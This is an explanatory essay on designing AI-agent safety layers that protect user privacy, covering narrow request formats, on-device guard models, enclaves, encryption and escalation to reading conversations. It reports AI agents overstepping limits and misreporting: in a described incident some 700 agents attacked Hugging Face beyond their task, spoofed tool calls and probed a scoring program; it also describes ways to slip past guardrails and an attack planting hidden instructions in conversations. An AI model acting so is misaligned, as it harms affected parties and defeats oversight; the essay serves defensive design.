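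Deleting the memo early is enough, because neither the bank nor the safety layer needs it. This keeps the memo from both of them, and from the user's husband when he opens the bank statement. The bank does need the destination account number, but the layer can manage with "own account: yes". The call then exists in two versions, and the layer's approval is useful only if something guarantees that both describe the same transfer.

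## How can blindness be built in rather than promised?

A company can adopt a rule that its safety layer won't use the conversation, or it can build the layer so that it never receives the conversation. In *Engineering Privacy*, Spiekermann and Cranor (2009) call the first approach privacy-by-policy and the second privacy-by-architecture. Kafura's lecture slides on their work, *Design for Privacy* (2009), define policy as the rules that control a system and architecture as the way it is built.

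Privacy-by-policy relies largely on notice and choice. The company receives the data, explains how it will use it and offers some options. The slides give two ways to reduce the data a company receives. A location service can work without sending the user's position to a central server, and a person can complete a transaction by proving a role or a right instead of her identity. For example, a safety layer could confirm that the destination account belongs to the user without identifying the user.

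Spiekermann and Cranor relate people's privacy concerns to how systems transfer, store and process data. Many promises cover only one of these activities. For example, CrowdStrike's product for Copilot Studio doesn't analyse the user's messages, but it still receives them, and CrowdStrike lists the latest message and the recent history among the data it logs. An administrator can choose to log only metadata, but another administrator can reverse that choice.

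Article 25 of the GDPR covers both approaches, since it requires suitable technology as well as restrictive default settings.

### How promises fail

A software upgrade can expand what an organisation logs without anyone there deciding to collect more. Claude Code can send a record of its activity to the monitoring system of the organisation that uses it. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) added the text of the model's responses to what this record can contain. Organisations that already logged users' prompts began to receive the responses too when they upgraded, unless they set a new variable to log prompts only. According to the release note, this variable follows the existing one for prompts if nobody sets it.

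Anthropic announced the change and explained how to opt out, so it didn't break a promise. But an employee who had accepted that her company logged her prompts probably wouldn't have read the release notes. If the woman had asked an assistant at work how to reach the shelter, the reply might have contained more about her plans than her question did.

Software can also fail to apply the settings correctly. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* (2026) lists a bug that let a project's settings switch on logging of raw API bodies, the complete messages exchanged with the model's servers. Another bug let a lower-level setting send detailed traces that bypassed the collection point administrators had set. Anthropic corrected both in August 2026. Neither bug shows that a conversation leaked, but administrators who chose the right settings could still have lacked the protection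 they expected.

A company that has stored the conversation can later decide to use it for something else. CrowdStrike's customers can view the data the product collects and analyse it in CrowdStrike's general security software. An employer that installed the product to check tool calls therefore also has a record of what employees told the agent. The product also has a mode that only records activity and applies no rules.

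A policy doesn't bind an intruder. Someone who breaks into the vendor's servers gets whatever is stored there, including messages the vendor promised never to analyse.

Courts can override a promise too. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and in May 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (Wang, 2025), covered even logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete.

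According to VentureBeat, the order affected users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, even if they deleted their chats or used temporary ones. It also affected companies using OpenAI's API, unless OpenAI had agreed not to retain their data. Enterprise and education customers were exempt. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

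If the woman had told ChatGPT about the shelter in June 2025 and then deleted the conversation so her husband wouldn't find it, OpenAI would still have had to keep the chat.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that logs already saved stayed accessible, and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged. OpenAI said in an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that it no longer had to retain conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The Times was still demanding that OpenAI keep a specific set of data from April to September.

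The plaintiffs then obtained some of the conversations. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that they first asked for 120 million logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. On 5 January 2026, a district judge confirmed that OpenAI had to produce all 20 million, because even conversations that didn't involve those works could show whether ChatGPT competes with the works it was trained on.

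The judge called users' privacy interests "sincere", but considered that the limited sample, the removal of identifying information and a court order restricting the use of the logs protected them adequately. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones are tapped, because the users had sent their messages to OpenAI voluntarily. Removing names would protect the woman less than most users, since a description of her journey to the shelter might identify her to her husband.

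In March 2026, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July, the news organisations asked for sanctions and accused the company of deleting conversation logs (Moreno, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, 2026). OpenAI denied violating the preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). As of 2 November, the court had not ruled on the main copyright question (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

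So a company that stores conversations can face complaints from users for keeping them and from opponents in court for deleting them. The case involved an AI model company, but a court could give a security vendor a similar order, and the husband's lawyer might ask for one in a divorce. If the vendor has never received the conversation, it has nothing to preserve. To get conversations, a court would first have to make the vendor rebuild its product, a much larger demand than telling it to stop deleting.

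### A request with no room for the conversation

The most direct way to build a blind layer is to give it a request format that doesn't include the conversation. GitHub's command-line programming agent, Copilot CLI, already uses such a format. Organisations can attach their own program as a "hook" that runs before each tool call and can allow or deny it. According to GitHub, the hook receives the session's identifier, the time, the working directory, and the tool's name and arguments. The input format has no field for the user's prompt, the chat history or the results of earlier tools.

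AWS's standard rules for AgentCore are similarly narrow. The format comes automatically from the list of tools and their parameters, and AWS states that policies can't define new entity types. Copilot Studio's format, by contrast, requires the user's message.

Copilot CLI's hook still receives arguments in full, including any private text the agent has put in them. A stricter request for the woman's transfer could contain only numbers, yes-or-no facts and a tool name from a fixed list:

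```
{
  "request_id": 58213,
  "tool": "transfer",
  "amount_eur": 4000,
  "caller_holds_source": true,
  "caller_holds_destination": true,
  "approved_limit_eur": 4000,
  "approvals_left": 1
}
```

The tool and the amount come from the agent's call, and the two facts about ownership come from the bank. The last two lines come from a confirmation screen or a signed authority record. Both would be zero on the evening of the theft, so the layer could tell her transfer from the thief's without reading anything she wrote. There is no memo, because a gateway has already deleted it, and no field that a program could copy a sentence into.

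The bank needs the real account numbers, which the layer doesn't receive, so something has to tie the layer's approval to the right transfer. The gateway can store the complete call under the number 58213 and prevent changes to it. If the layer approves 58213, the gateway runs exactly that call. To send 5,000 euros instead, the agent has to submit a new call and get a new number. The bank must still trust the gateway to describe the call correctly, but the gateway can be ordinary code that people can inspect.

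### Closing the other routes

Limiting what the safety layer is sent doesn't help much if it can find the conversation elsewhere. Copilot CLI's other hooks receive more than the one that runs before a tool. A hook that runs when the user submits a prompt receives the prompt's text, and one that runs when the agent finishes a turn receives the location of the session's transcript. All of these hooks can be shell scripts on the user's machine, so a script running under the user's account might open the transcript even though the transcript wasn't mentioned in the request it received.

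A safety layer inside the agent's program shares the agent's memory, which holds the whole conversation, so the layer should run as a separate process with its own credentials. Its account should not have permission to read the folder or database that stores the conversation, and the layer should be able to connect only to the sources it needs, such as the bank's ownership records. AWS's policy layer runs outside the agent's code, which makes this separation easier.

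The program that prepares the request should build a new message from a fixed list of fields. Deleting private fields from an existing message is less safe, because a later version of the message may contain a field that nobody thought to delete. This program has to run where the conversation already is, as does the writer of an authority record.

The layer should then reject any request with an unexpected field. Otherwise, if an update added the user's prompt to the request, the layer could receive it for months before anyone noticed. Common practice is to accept such requests. Microsoft tells security vendors that their software should tolerate unexpected fields, and GitHub's Java software for its hook ignores them. This is sensible for compatibility, since old software keeps running when the sender adds a field.

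Rejecting the request must also stop the action. In Copilot CLI, the agent carries on if a hook crashes or takes too long, so a layer that finds an unexpected field has to return an explicit refusal. If it only stopped with an error, the transfer would go through. Microsoft says Copilot Studio runs the tool if the vendor doesn't answer within one second, but according to CrowdStrike's setup instructions, an administrator can choose to block it instead.

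A format that is narrow today may widen when customers want better rules. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an optional addition to AgentCore that lets rules, written in a language called Dogwood, use earlier calls from the same session. Unlike the Cedar rules described earlier, Dogwood rules can count transfers and add up their amounts. A sample rule from AWS permits a transfer only if the agent has looked up the destination account's balance within the past hour. This resembles the check in the bank's rule set on where account numbers came from.

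To apply such rules, the service records earlier events, and a rule can refer to their inputs and outputs. If the assistant's email tool used the same gateway, the record might include the shelter's emails. AWS limits each condition to the past 24 hours, but the record itself may be kept longer. The bank could avoid the problem by keeping only the facts it needs, such as whether the accounts were listed and whether the inbox was opened.

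The limits on the number of transfers also apply only within one session, and the calling program chooses the session's identifier. If a hijacked agent could choose the identifier, it could start a new session for each transfer and continue indefinitely. The gateway should therefore assign the identifier.

### What the layer may remember

The layer could handle each request correctly and still build up a revealing log. For the transfer, this line is enough:

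`58213 | 21:14 | allow | rule 6`

The reason should come from a fixed list, because free text makes it easy to copy in details of the call. Microsoft's response format has a numeric reason code, but also a written reason and a diagnostics field. In its example of a blocked email, the diagnostics repeat the suspicious address in full. A log of the response would contain part of the call, even if the operator had decided not to log calls. If the blocked call were an email to the shelter, the log would contain the shelter's address.

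Such a short log makes errors harder to investigate. If the woman complains that the layer blocked her, "rule 6" shows which check failed but not which value caused it. The bank can look up the number 58213 in its own records, which already contain the accounts and the amount, so the layer doesn't need to keep a second copy.

How long the layer keeps a log entry depends on what the entry is for. The operator can delete a note that the agent recently opened an inbox when the task ends. A record of decisions may have to last until customers can no longer dispute a payment, or longer if the law requires it. Short retention is the weakest part of the design because it relies on the operator's promise to delete data, and a court can order the operator to keep that data, as one did with OpenAI. Leaving the conversation out of the log is more reliable because nobody has to delete it later.

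### A test with planted text

An operator can test the whole arrangement by planting phrases that would never occur naturally and looking for them in places they shouldn't reach:

1. Put a different phrase in each source of private text: the user's message, the agent's reply, its reasoning and an email that it reads. The user's message might contain "violet-harbour-31".
2. Run ordinary tasks, and cause some failures as well. Include a refused transfer, a timeout and a crash, because error reports may copy an entire request.
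3. Search everything the layer has received or stored for each phrase, including its logs, crash reports and backups.
4. Check that the search works by sending something the layer should receive, such as an unusual amount of 4,013 euros.

Using different phrases in the user's messages and the agent's reply helps to locate a leak. If only the reply's phrase appears in a log, the user's messages are probably not the source. A company that had run this test before and after Claude Code's June upgrade could have seen the model's responses appear in its records. The test is therefore most useful when a company requires each new version to pass it before installation.

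The test can't prove that the layer is blind. It covers only the routes that the tasks used, and an exact search misses phrases that the agent has reworded, as it would if the agent wrote "separation" in a memo instead of "leaving my husband". The request format and the separate credentials have to provide the protection, and the test looks for mistakes in them.

### A layer that reads the conversation on the user's phone

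A narrow interface works badly for an agent that controls a phone by tapping the screen, because a tap has almost no parameters to judge. The other option is to let the layer read everything but keep its operator from doing so. The simplest way to do this is to run the layer on the user's device.

MobileGrail, the small guardrail from the test with 35 pairs of identical actions, is such a layer. It reads the user's request and the current screen, so it isn't blind, but it can judge actions without any screen leaving the phone. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much larger cloud model, on 210 recordings with violations and 210 harmless counterparts.

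| Measure | MobileGrail | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Violations intercepted | 76.2% | 95.5% |
| Violations allowed | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| Harmless tasks interrupted | 15.7% | 7.6% |

A violation counts as intercepted if the layer labels the decisive action unsafe and blocks it, which is why the first two rows don't add up to 100%. MobileGrail let through about six times as many violations as the cloud model and interrupted twice as many harmless tasks.

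Gemini had advantages besides its size. It generated the explanations and labels that MobileGrail learned from, and it received detailed rules for each app during the test, while MobileGrail received only short general ones. Reading on the device doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy this much. A 27-billion-parameter model with the detailed rules intercepted 80.7%, only slightly more than the two-billion-parameter MobileGrail, and interrupted 17.1% of the harmless tasks.

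The 76.2% version isn't the one that Zhang and colleagues timed on a phone. For that test they compressed versions that hadn't gone through the final stage of training, reinforcement learning, by storing each parameter with fewer bits. They ran them on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a processor for high-end phones:

| Version | Violations intercepted | Median time per action | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, short explanations | 71.7% | 5.61 seconds | 3.79 GiB |
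| 4 bits, short explanations | 71.4% | 4.70 seconds | 3.67 GiB |
| 4 bits, long explanations | 71.0% | 5.94 seconds | 3.69 GiB |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in the cloud | 95.5% | 5.11 seconds | None on the phone for the model |

The fastest version was slightly quicker than the cloud model, whose time includes network delay. But the layer checks each tap, so it would add about 47 seconds to a task of about ten steps, the average length of the recordings used for training. Many people would accept that delay for a bank transfer but not for setting an alarm. A version based on another small model needed only 1.10 GiB of memory, but before compression it intercepted 59.3% of violations.

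Zhang and colleagues also used MobileGrail to guard a working agent on 110 tasks that included attacks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 because the agent could resume its work after the layer blocked a wrong step. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18 because an attack counts as partial if the layer interrupts it before its last step.

A safety layer that runs on the user's phone keeps the conversation from the layer's vendor, but not from the company whose cloud model runs the agent, or from someone who can unlock the phone, such as a husband who knows his wife's passcode.

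### A sealed program on someone else's computer

Larger guard models have to run on servers, and a server's operator can normally read whatever it processes. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. A program inside it can work on data that the machine's owner can't inspect. Phones use enclaves to protect fingerprints and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing".

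The user also needs to know which program is in the enclave, since a sealed program could still send her messages to its operator. Remote attestation provides that evidence. Let *f* be a program whose code is public, *x* its input and *s* a secret input, if there is one. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure:

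1. The operator loads *f* into the enclave, and the hardware platform records a measurement *m*, which is a hash of the program.
2. The program computes its result, *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*), and a second hash, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), which identifies the input and the result.
3. The platform signs a document containing *m* and *d* with a key that the operator can't use.
4. The user's device checks the signature. It also computes the expected measurement from the public code and compares it with *m*, and compares *d* with the hash of the input and result that it has.

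If the operator changes a line of the program, *m* changes and the last step fails. If someone alters the result on its way to the user, *d* no longer matches.

Jin and colleagues use this to prove that an agent's developer ran the guardrail it advertises. The enclave runs a program that contains a public guardrail and controls everything entering and leaving the agent. The developer then loads the agent as the secret input, so the agent's instructions stay private. With each answer, the user can receive a signed document showing that the guardrail ran.

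In tests with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS servers, the check detected all ten attempts to modify the guardrail's code, all 100 attempts to alter the signed document, and all 100 attempts to alter the answer. The enclave made the agent's answers and the guardrail's checks 25% to 38% slower, and producing the signed document took another tenth of a second. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the agent for about one cent an hour. Most of the difference comes from the extra memory the enclave needs.

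The proof shows that the guardrail ran, not that its judgement was right. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails used, found only 54% of the unsafe examples in the paper's test. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also study it and find inputs that it wrongly accepts. If the program around the guardrail has a flaw, the developer's agent might exploit it to run commands inside the enclave and bypass the check.

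This design also doesn't hide the user's input from the agent's developer. Jin and colleagues explicitly don't assume that it does, since the developer usually passes messages between the user and the agent. In their experiments, the agent's model and Llama Guard both ran on outside services, so the text also left the enclave. The woman could verify that a guardrail had checked her assistant's answer, but the developer and at least one other company could still receive the name of her shelter.

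To keep the conversation private, the guard model would have to run inside the enclave. This is realistic for a small model, since the compressed versions of MobileGrail need less than 4 GiB. The enclave would also have to create an encryption key and include its public half in the signed document. The woman's device would check the program, then encrypt her conversation with that public key so that only the checked program could read it. The operator would receive only the verdict.

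This would let her check that the layer keeps nothing, instead of relying on a promise. Anyone can read the public code to see whether it stores or forwards messages, and the measurement shows that the operator is running that code. On the republican account of privacy, this matters even if the operator is honest, because the operator can no longer change the program without her device detecting it.

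She still has to trust the company that makes or runs the enclave, here AWS. She also needs someone competent to have read the code. Every legitimate update produces a new measurement that somebody has to review. If her device automatically accepts any version on the vendor's own list, the vendor regains the power that the enclave was supposed to remove.

### Calculating with encrypted text

Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The woman's device would encrypt the conversation, and the vendor would run its guard model on the encrypted text to produce an encrypted verdict. Only the holder of the key could decrypt the verdict. That holder must then report it honestly, so the gateway or her device should hold the key, not the agent.

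A guard model that judges each call on encrypted text is not yet practical because it would be too slow. Copilot Studio waits one second for a safety layer's answer, which is a rough guide to how long users of agents will wait. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 took about 0.42 seconds on average without an enclave or any encrypted computation. It could take at most 2.4 times as long and still meet the limit, and homomorphic encryption slows a language model by far more than that.

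Simple rules can tolerate much more of the slowdown that encryption causes. Shavit's check of a call against a graph of expected steps could become more than 160,000 times slower and still finish within a second. Comparing an encrypted amount with an encrypted limit needs only a small calculation. But encryption also adds the least for these simple rules, because a narrow interface can already apply most of them without the conversation.

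Zero-knowledge proofs, a related technique, let someone prove a statement, such as "the approved limit is at least 4,000 euros", without revealing the data behind it. In principle, the woman's device could use one to prove that a particular guard model had read her conversation and allowed the transfer. Jin and colleagues call such proofs "prohibitive" for demonstrating the properties of AI models and present enclaves as the efficient alternative.

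### What each design requires

The enclave's overhead in this table comes from Jin and colleagues' tests, in which the models ran outside the enclave. A private version would probably have more overhead, because the enclave would have to run the guard model too.

| Design | Who is kept from the conversation | What she must still trust | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise not to analyse it, as in CrowdStrike's product | Nobody who can open the vendor's stored data | The vendor's settings, staff and security, and its ability to resist legal demands | Almost nothing to build |
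| A narrow request, as in Copilot CLI's hook or AWS's standard rules | The layer's operator, except for what the parameters reveal | The program that builds the request, and the separation of the layer from stored conversations | The two evenings look the same unless the request also includes her permission |
| A layer on her device, as with MobileGrail | The layer's vendor, but not the company that runs the agent's model or someone who can unlock her phone | Her device and the software updates it installs | 76.2% of violations intercepted instead of 95.5%; in compressed form, 71.4%, with 4.7 seconds per action and 3.67 GiB of memory |
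| A guard model in an enclave, with a check of its code before she sends anything | The layer's operator and its staff | The enclave's maker or host, and whoever reviews the code and its updates | At least 25% to 38% more time, and a server that costs 18.5 times as much per hour |
| Homomorphic encryption | Everyone without the key, including the layer's operator | The encryption software, and whoever opens and reports the verdict | Too slow for a language model that must answer within a second; more realistic for simple rules |

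## When should the layer be allowed to look at the conversation?

A narrow request format keeps the conversation out of the safety layer, but the company that runs the agent's model usually still has a copy. An operator could therefore withhold conversations from the layer and still let someone consult that copy in exceptional cases. Whether the operator should allow this depends partly on who is causing the danger.

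An agent may exceed its instructions, for example by transferring 40,000 euros instead of 4,000. An outsider may redirect it, as the thief does with his email. Or the user may intend harm. Suppose the woman's husband asks his own assistant to find out where she has gone, and it proposes to look up her phone's location.

A layer with a record of what the user authorised can stop both the overpayment and the theft, because the woman permitted neither. It would not stop the husband's lookup, because he asked for it and would approve it on a confirmation screen.

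### What can a blind layer do about a harmful user?

Without reading the conversation, the layer can enforce limits that apply whatever the user wants. A location service can refuse to answer unless the phone's owner has agreed to share her location with the person asking, since the backend stores that permission. A bank can refuse payments to accounts that customers have reported for fraud, and an email gateway can limit how many strangers an assistant writes to in an hour. Auto mode's ban on sending secrets to outside destinations works the same way.

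Such limits stop the husband without anyone reading why he wants the location. They also stop a father whose missing teenager never switched on location sharing. The layer can't distinguish the two cases, so the operator has to choose a limit it would defend to both men.

The agent's model is another defence, since it receives the husband's request and can refuse it. But Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a 2025 benchmark in which many leading models carried out openly malicious tasks even when the prompt used no trick to get around their training.

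### What would an exception be for?

Some severe harms consist of steps that look ordinary. If the location service refuses, the husband might have his assistant hire a car for Saturday, list the primary schools in a nearby town and find out when the school day ends. No sensible limit would forbid these steps, because parents who are moving house take them too, but his messages might reveal his purpose.

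However, ordinary calls give the layer no reason to open his conversation. Unless it reads everyone's, someone else, such as the woman or the police, has to report a problem first. He also writes the conversation himself, so if he knows that somebody may read it, he can falsely tell the assistant that the family is moving. An exception that lets the layer read conversations would therefore catch careless users more often than careful ones.

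A more everyday reason to look at the conversation is that a user disputes a decision. For *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) searched 63 public papers, manuals and policy documents about agents for ways to challenge an agent's actions. Of these, 40 clearly described how the system controls tools and 37 how it records activity, but only two clearly described how to repair a wrong action and one how to contest it. The sample isn't representative, and companies may have procedures they don't publish, but a user whose agent is blocked will often find no published way to appeal.

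The reviewer of an appeal doesn't need the whole conversation. If the layer blocks the woman's transfer, the reviewer needs the call, the rule that stopped it and evidence that she wanted it, which she can supply herself. If the layer allows the transfer and her husband complains, he is what Shi and DiFranzo call an affected third party. They suggest such a person may need to know only what happened, on what claimed authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. The bank can tell him that an account holder approved the payment without telling him why.

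The strongest reason for access is to investigate an incident after it happens. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) explains that activity logs can connect an agent's behaviour to particular user choices, but that more detailed logs are more useful and more intrusive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to establish a cause. User prompts help them identify problems in the task or its surroundings, such as an ambiguous request. The agent's reasoning and actions also help them find faults in the system's design and in how the agent handled the task.

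They recommend that incident reports contain redacted logs, and that companies keep the complete logs for a limited period in case investigators ask for them. Companies could keep them longer for agents that help with financial decisions or have access to users' accounts, which would include the woman's assistant. These recommendations apply to the agent's developer and the company deploying it, so an outside safety layer doesn't need to keep a second copy of the conversation for investigators.

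### What did investigators need in the Hugging Face case?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack software when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents posted on an unauthorised message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

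The investigators read no users' conversations, because the agents had no users. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the runs as internal evaluations under reduced safeguards. But the investigators still needed the equivalent of a user's request, and one of their seven questions was what prompts and instructions the agents had received. The instructions told each agent to exploit only one specified weakness, so the investigators could tell that the agents had exceeded their task. METR adds that agents may have treated assignments from other agents on the message board as instructions, so one incident can involve both overstepping and redirection.

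Tool calls alone would have been an unreliable record. Over 7% of the transcripts contained calls that the agents had spoofed, so the recorded command wasn't the one that ran. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The Decoder had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they broke in mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

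The case supports keeping records of an agent's instructions, actions and reasoning. It can't show that investigators can do without users' conversations, because a household assistant's transcript contains the user's messages and its reasoning repeats them. To investigate the theft, they would need the woman's request for a summary, the thief's email and the steps that led to the transfer. The complete transcript would also contain every other email in her inbox.

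But an extract can leave out too much. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196 from agents that had used the message board, and METR believes the broader data greatly strengthened the investigation. Investigators should therefore be able to ask for more, and the company under investigation should not have the final say over what is relevant.

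### A ladder of escalation

An operator can arrange the sources of evidence in order of how much they reveal, and move to the next only if the previous one leaves real doubt. For the woman's transfer, there could be five steps:

| Step | What it reveals | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide from the call | A transfer of 4,000 euros between two accounts she holds | The layer's operator |
| 2. Consult the authority record | That she permitted one such transfer tonight | The layer's operator |
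| 3. Ask her | Her answer, and the fact that a transfer is waiting | The layer's operator, and anyone who can see her screen |
| 4. Let her release an excerpt | The sentences she selects | A reviewer |
| 5. Open the conversation after two people approve | Everything in the part they open, possibly including the shelter | An investigator; the two approvers see only the reason for the request |

The first step can include a lookup in the bank's records. If the lookup fails, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that the agent make one more check, then hand the decision to someone else rather than guess. They also recommend recording the unmet condition, the response and the outcome for each pause. That record can show, without quoting the user, why a case moved to a later step.

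The fourth step suits requests that are hard to interpret. If the woman wrote "Take out what I'll need for the first month", she could release the two messages in which she and the assistant worked out the sum. Her device should show her exactly what it will send. But an excerpt is unlikely to expose misuse by the person who selects it, since the husband would choose an innocent one.

The fifth step is for serious incidents and for suspicion of the user. The two approvers should work for different organisations, so that one employer can't instruct both. Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege. If a lock needs two keys, one person's mistake or dishonesty isn't enough to open it.

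Cryptography can enforce the rule. The company that holds the conversation encrypts a copy with a key *k* and generates a random number *r* of the same length. One approver receives *r* and the other receives *k* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Each share alone reveals nothing about *k*, but combining them with ⊕ gives *k* back. This protects only the encrypted copy. If the model company also keeps a readable copy, its staff may be able to open it without asking anyone.

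A log should record who opened the conversation, when, why and which messages they read. The woman should receive a copy of that entry, although an investigator may need to delay telling a suspect. Step 5 could take hours, and the layer has to hold or refuse the transfer in the meantime, which is a good reason to settle almost everything in the first three steps.

### How many sessions would an exception open?

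Even a rare exception can affect many people, because an agent makes many calls in one session. If the layer opens the conversation on a share *r* of calls, and the calls are independent of each other, the share of sessions with at least one opening is:

1 − (1 − *r*)^50 for a session of 50 calls

The first and last rows of this table use auto mode's rates of wrongly blocked calls as examples of how often a layer might be uncertain.

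| Calls on which the layer reads | Sessions opened if calls are independent | If all doubtful calls fall in a tenth of sessions | If a session's calls are all doubtful or none are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 18.2% | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 9.9% | 1% |
| 8.5% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 8.5% |

If the layer reads the conversation on 0.4% of calls, a user with ten independent sessions of this length has an 87% chance of having at least one conversation read. To read the conversation in only 1% of sessions, the layer could do so on no more than about one call in 5,000.

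Real calls are not independent. One unusual task may produce several doubtful calls, while a whole session of routine file edits produces none. This clustering doesn't change the average number of openings per session (0.2 at a rate of 0.4%), but it concentrates them in fewer sessions. The third column assumes that all doubtful calls fall in one session in ten and that calls within those sessions are independent. The last column shows the extreme case of clustering.

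Clustering therefore keeps the layer out of most users' conversations, but not those of people doing something unusual. A woman who moves money out of a shared account late at night, books a one-way taxi and cancels her family plans could trigger the exception repeatedly. The layer might therefore open the conversations of the people with the most to lose more often than anyone else's.

The ladder reduces these numbers. Suppose 0.4% of calls are doubtful, the authority record settles nine in ten of them, and asking the user settles nine in ten of the rest. The layer would then need to read any of the conversation for only 0.004% of calls. That is about 0.2% of sessions if the calls are independent, and in most of those sessions an excerpt might be enough.

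### Can an operator find misuse without reading individual conversations?

An operator doesn't need the husband's messages to learn that many users ask assistants to trace a partner who has left. Aggregate analysis can show this, and the operator could respond by restricting the location tool for everyone. *Clio* (2024) introduced Anthropic's system for this analysis, now called Anthropic Insights, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how it works. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The software groups similar answers and drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. Claude then describes the remaining groups, and researchers receive only the descriptions and counts.

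Three outside research groups each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. When the results show misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregate data to its Safeguards team. The company acknowledges that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a result. It warns in its guidance that the descriptions sometimes reflect the worst interpretation, and that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one. A group labelled "locating a former partner" might be mostly parents arranging to collect their children, so an operator should look for other evidence before restricting a tool.

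An attacker can also manipulate the groups so that the results expose someone. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) demonstrated this in *CLIOPATRA*, using a local copy of Clio and invented medical chats. If the system drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions for the models that process them. If the target's chat joins them, the group reaches 50 and its description may name the target's illness. An attacker who knew only the target's age, gender and one symptom extracted the illness in up to 65% of cases, and the answers the attack produced were almost never wrong.

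Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but impractical, partly because it samples at random and publishes the sampling period only afterwards. If a study included one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's chat would still probably not be in it. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that the audit didn't consider this. The woman's husband is unlikely to manage such an attack, but the system offers no mathematical guarantee, so her protection depends on the attack being difficult.

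Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, offer such a guarantee through differential privacy. Let *D* and *D′* be two collections of conversations that differ in only one, let *M* be the program that produces the report, and let *R* be any set of possible reports. The program is differentially private if:

P(*M*(*D*) in *R*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) in *R*) + δ

Here ε and δ are small numbers that the operator chooses. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, adding the woman's conversation could raise the chance of any particular result from 10% to at most about 11%. This limit holds no matter how many chats an attacker plants. Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its image generator to do, without viewing individual images or conversations, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Kairouz worked on both *CLIOPATRA*, which criticizes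 Anthropic's approach, and *Urania*, which offers an alternative.

Because the guarantee means that adding one conversation barely changes the report, an operator can't learn from the report that one user is planning something terrible. Aggregate analysis can help the operator choose better limits for everyone, but it can't replace an investigation of the husband.

### Should there be an exception at all?

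The case against an exception is that it requires access to conversations, and such access tends to acquire new uses. Clio began as an internal tool, and by 2026 Anthropic was giving its results to outside researchers and considering how to expand the programme. This is a mild example, because Anthropic announced the change and still shares only aggregates. Incidents add stronger pressure to widen access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI planned more monitoring of its agents' reasoning. If a company did the same in customers' sessions, the monitor would read much of what the customers had written.

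The case for an exception is that without one, the layer may fail when the stakes are highest. If the woman reports that her husband is following her, the police can't find out whether he planned it from a layer that had access only to a hired car and a list of schools.

But if the model company still has the conversation, the police can seek a court order for it instead of relying on the layer for the answer. The evidence is unavailable only if nobody kept it, for example because the company had agreed not to retain the customer's data. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that strict conditions for such agreements could reduce misuse.

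The power to make an exception should therefore stay with whoever already holds the conversation. The layer's operator should have no key and should only be able to pause an action and request a review. The model company could still widen its own access, but a second organisation would not gain the same power. The company should also publish how often the two approvers open a conversation, so that outsiders would notice if ten openings a year became ten thousand.
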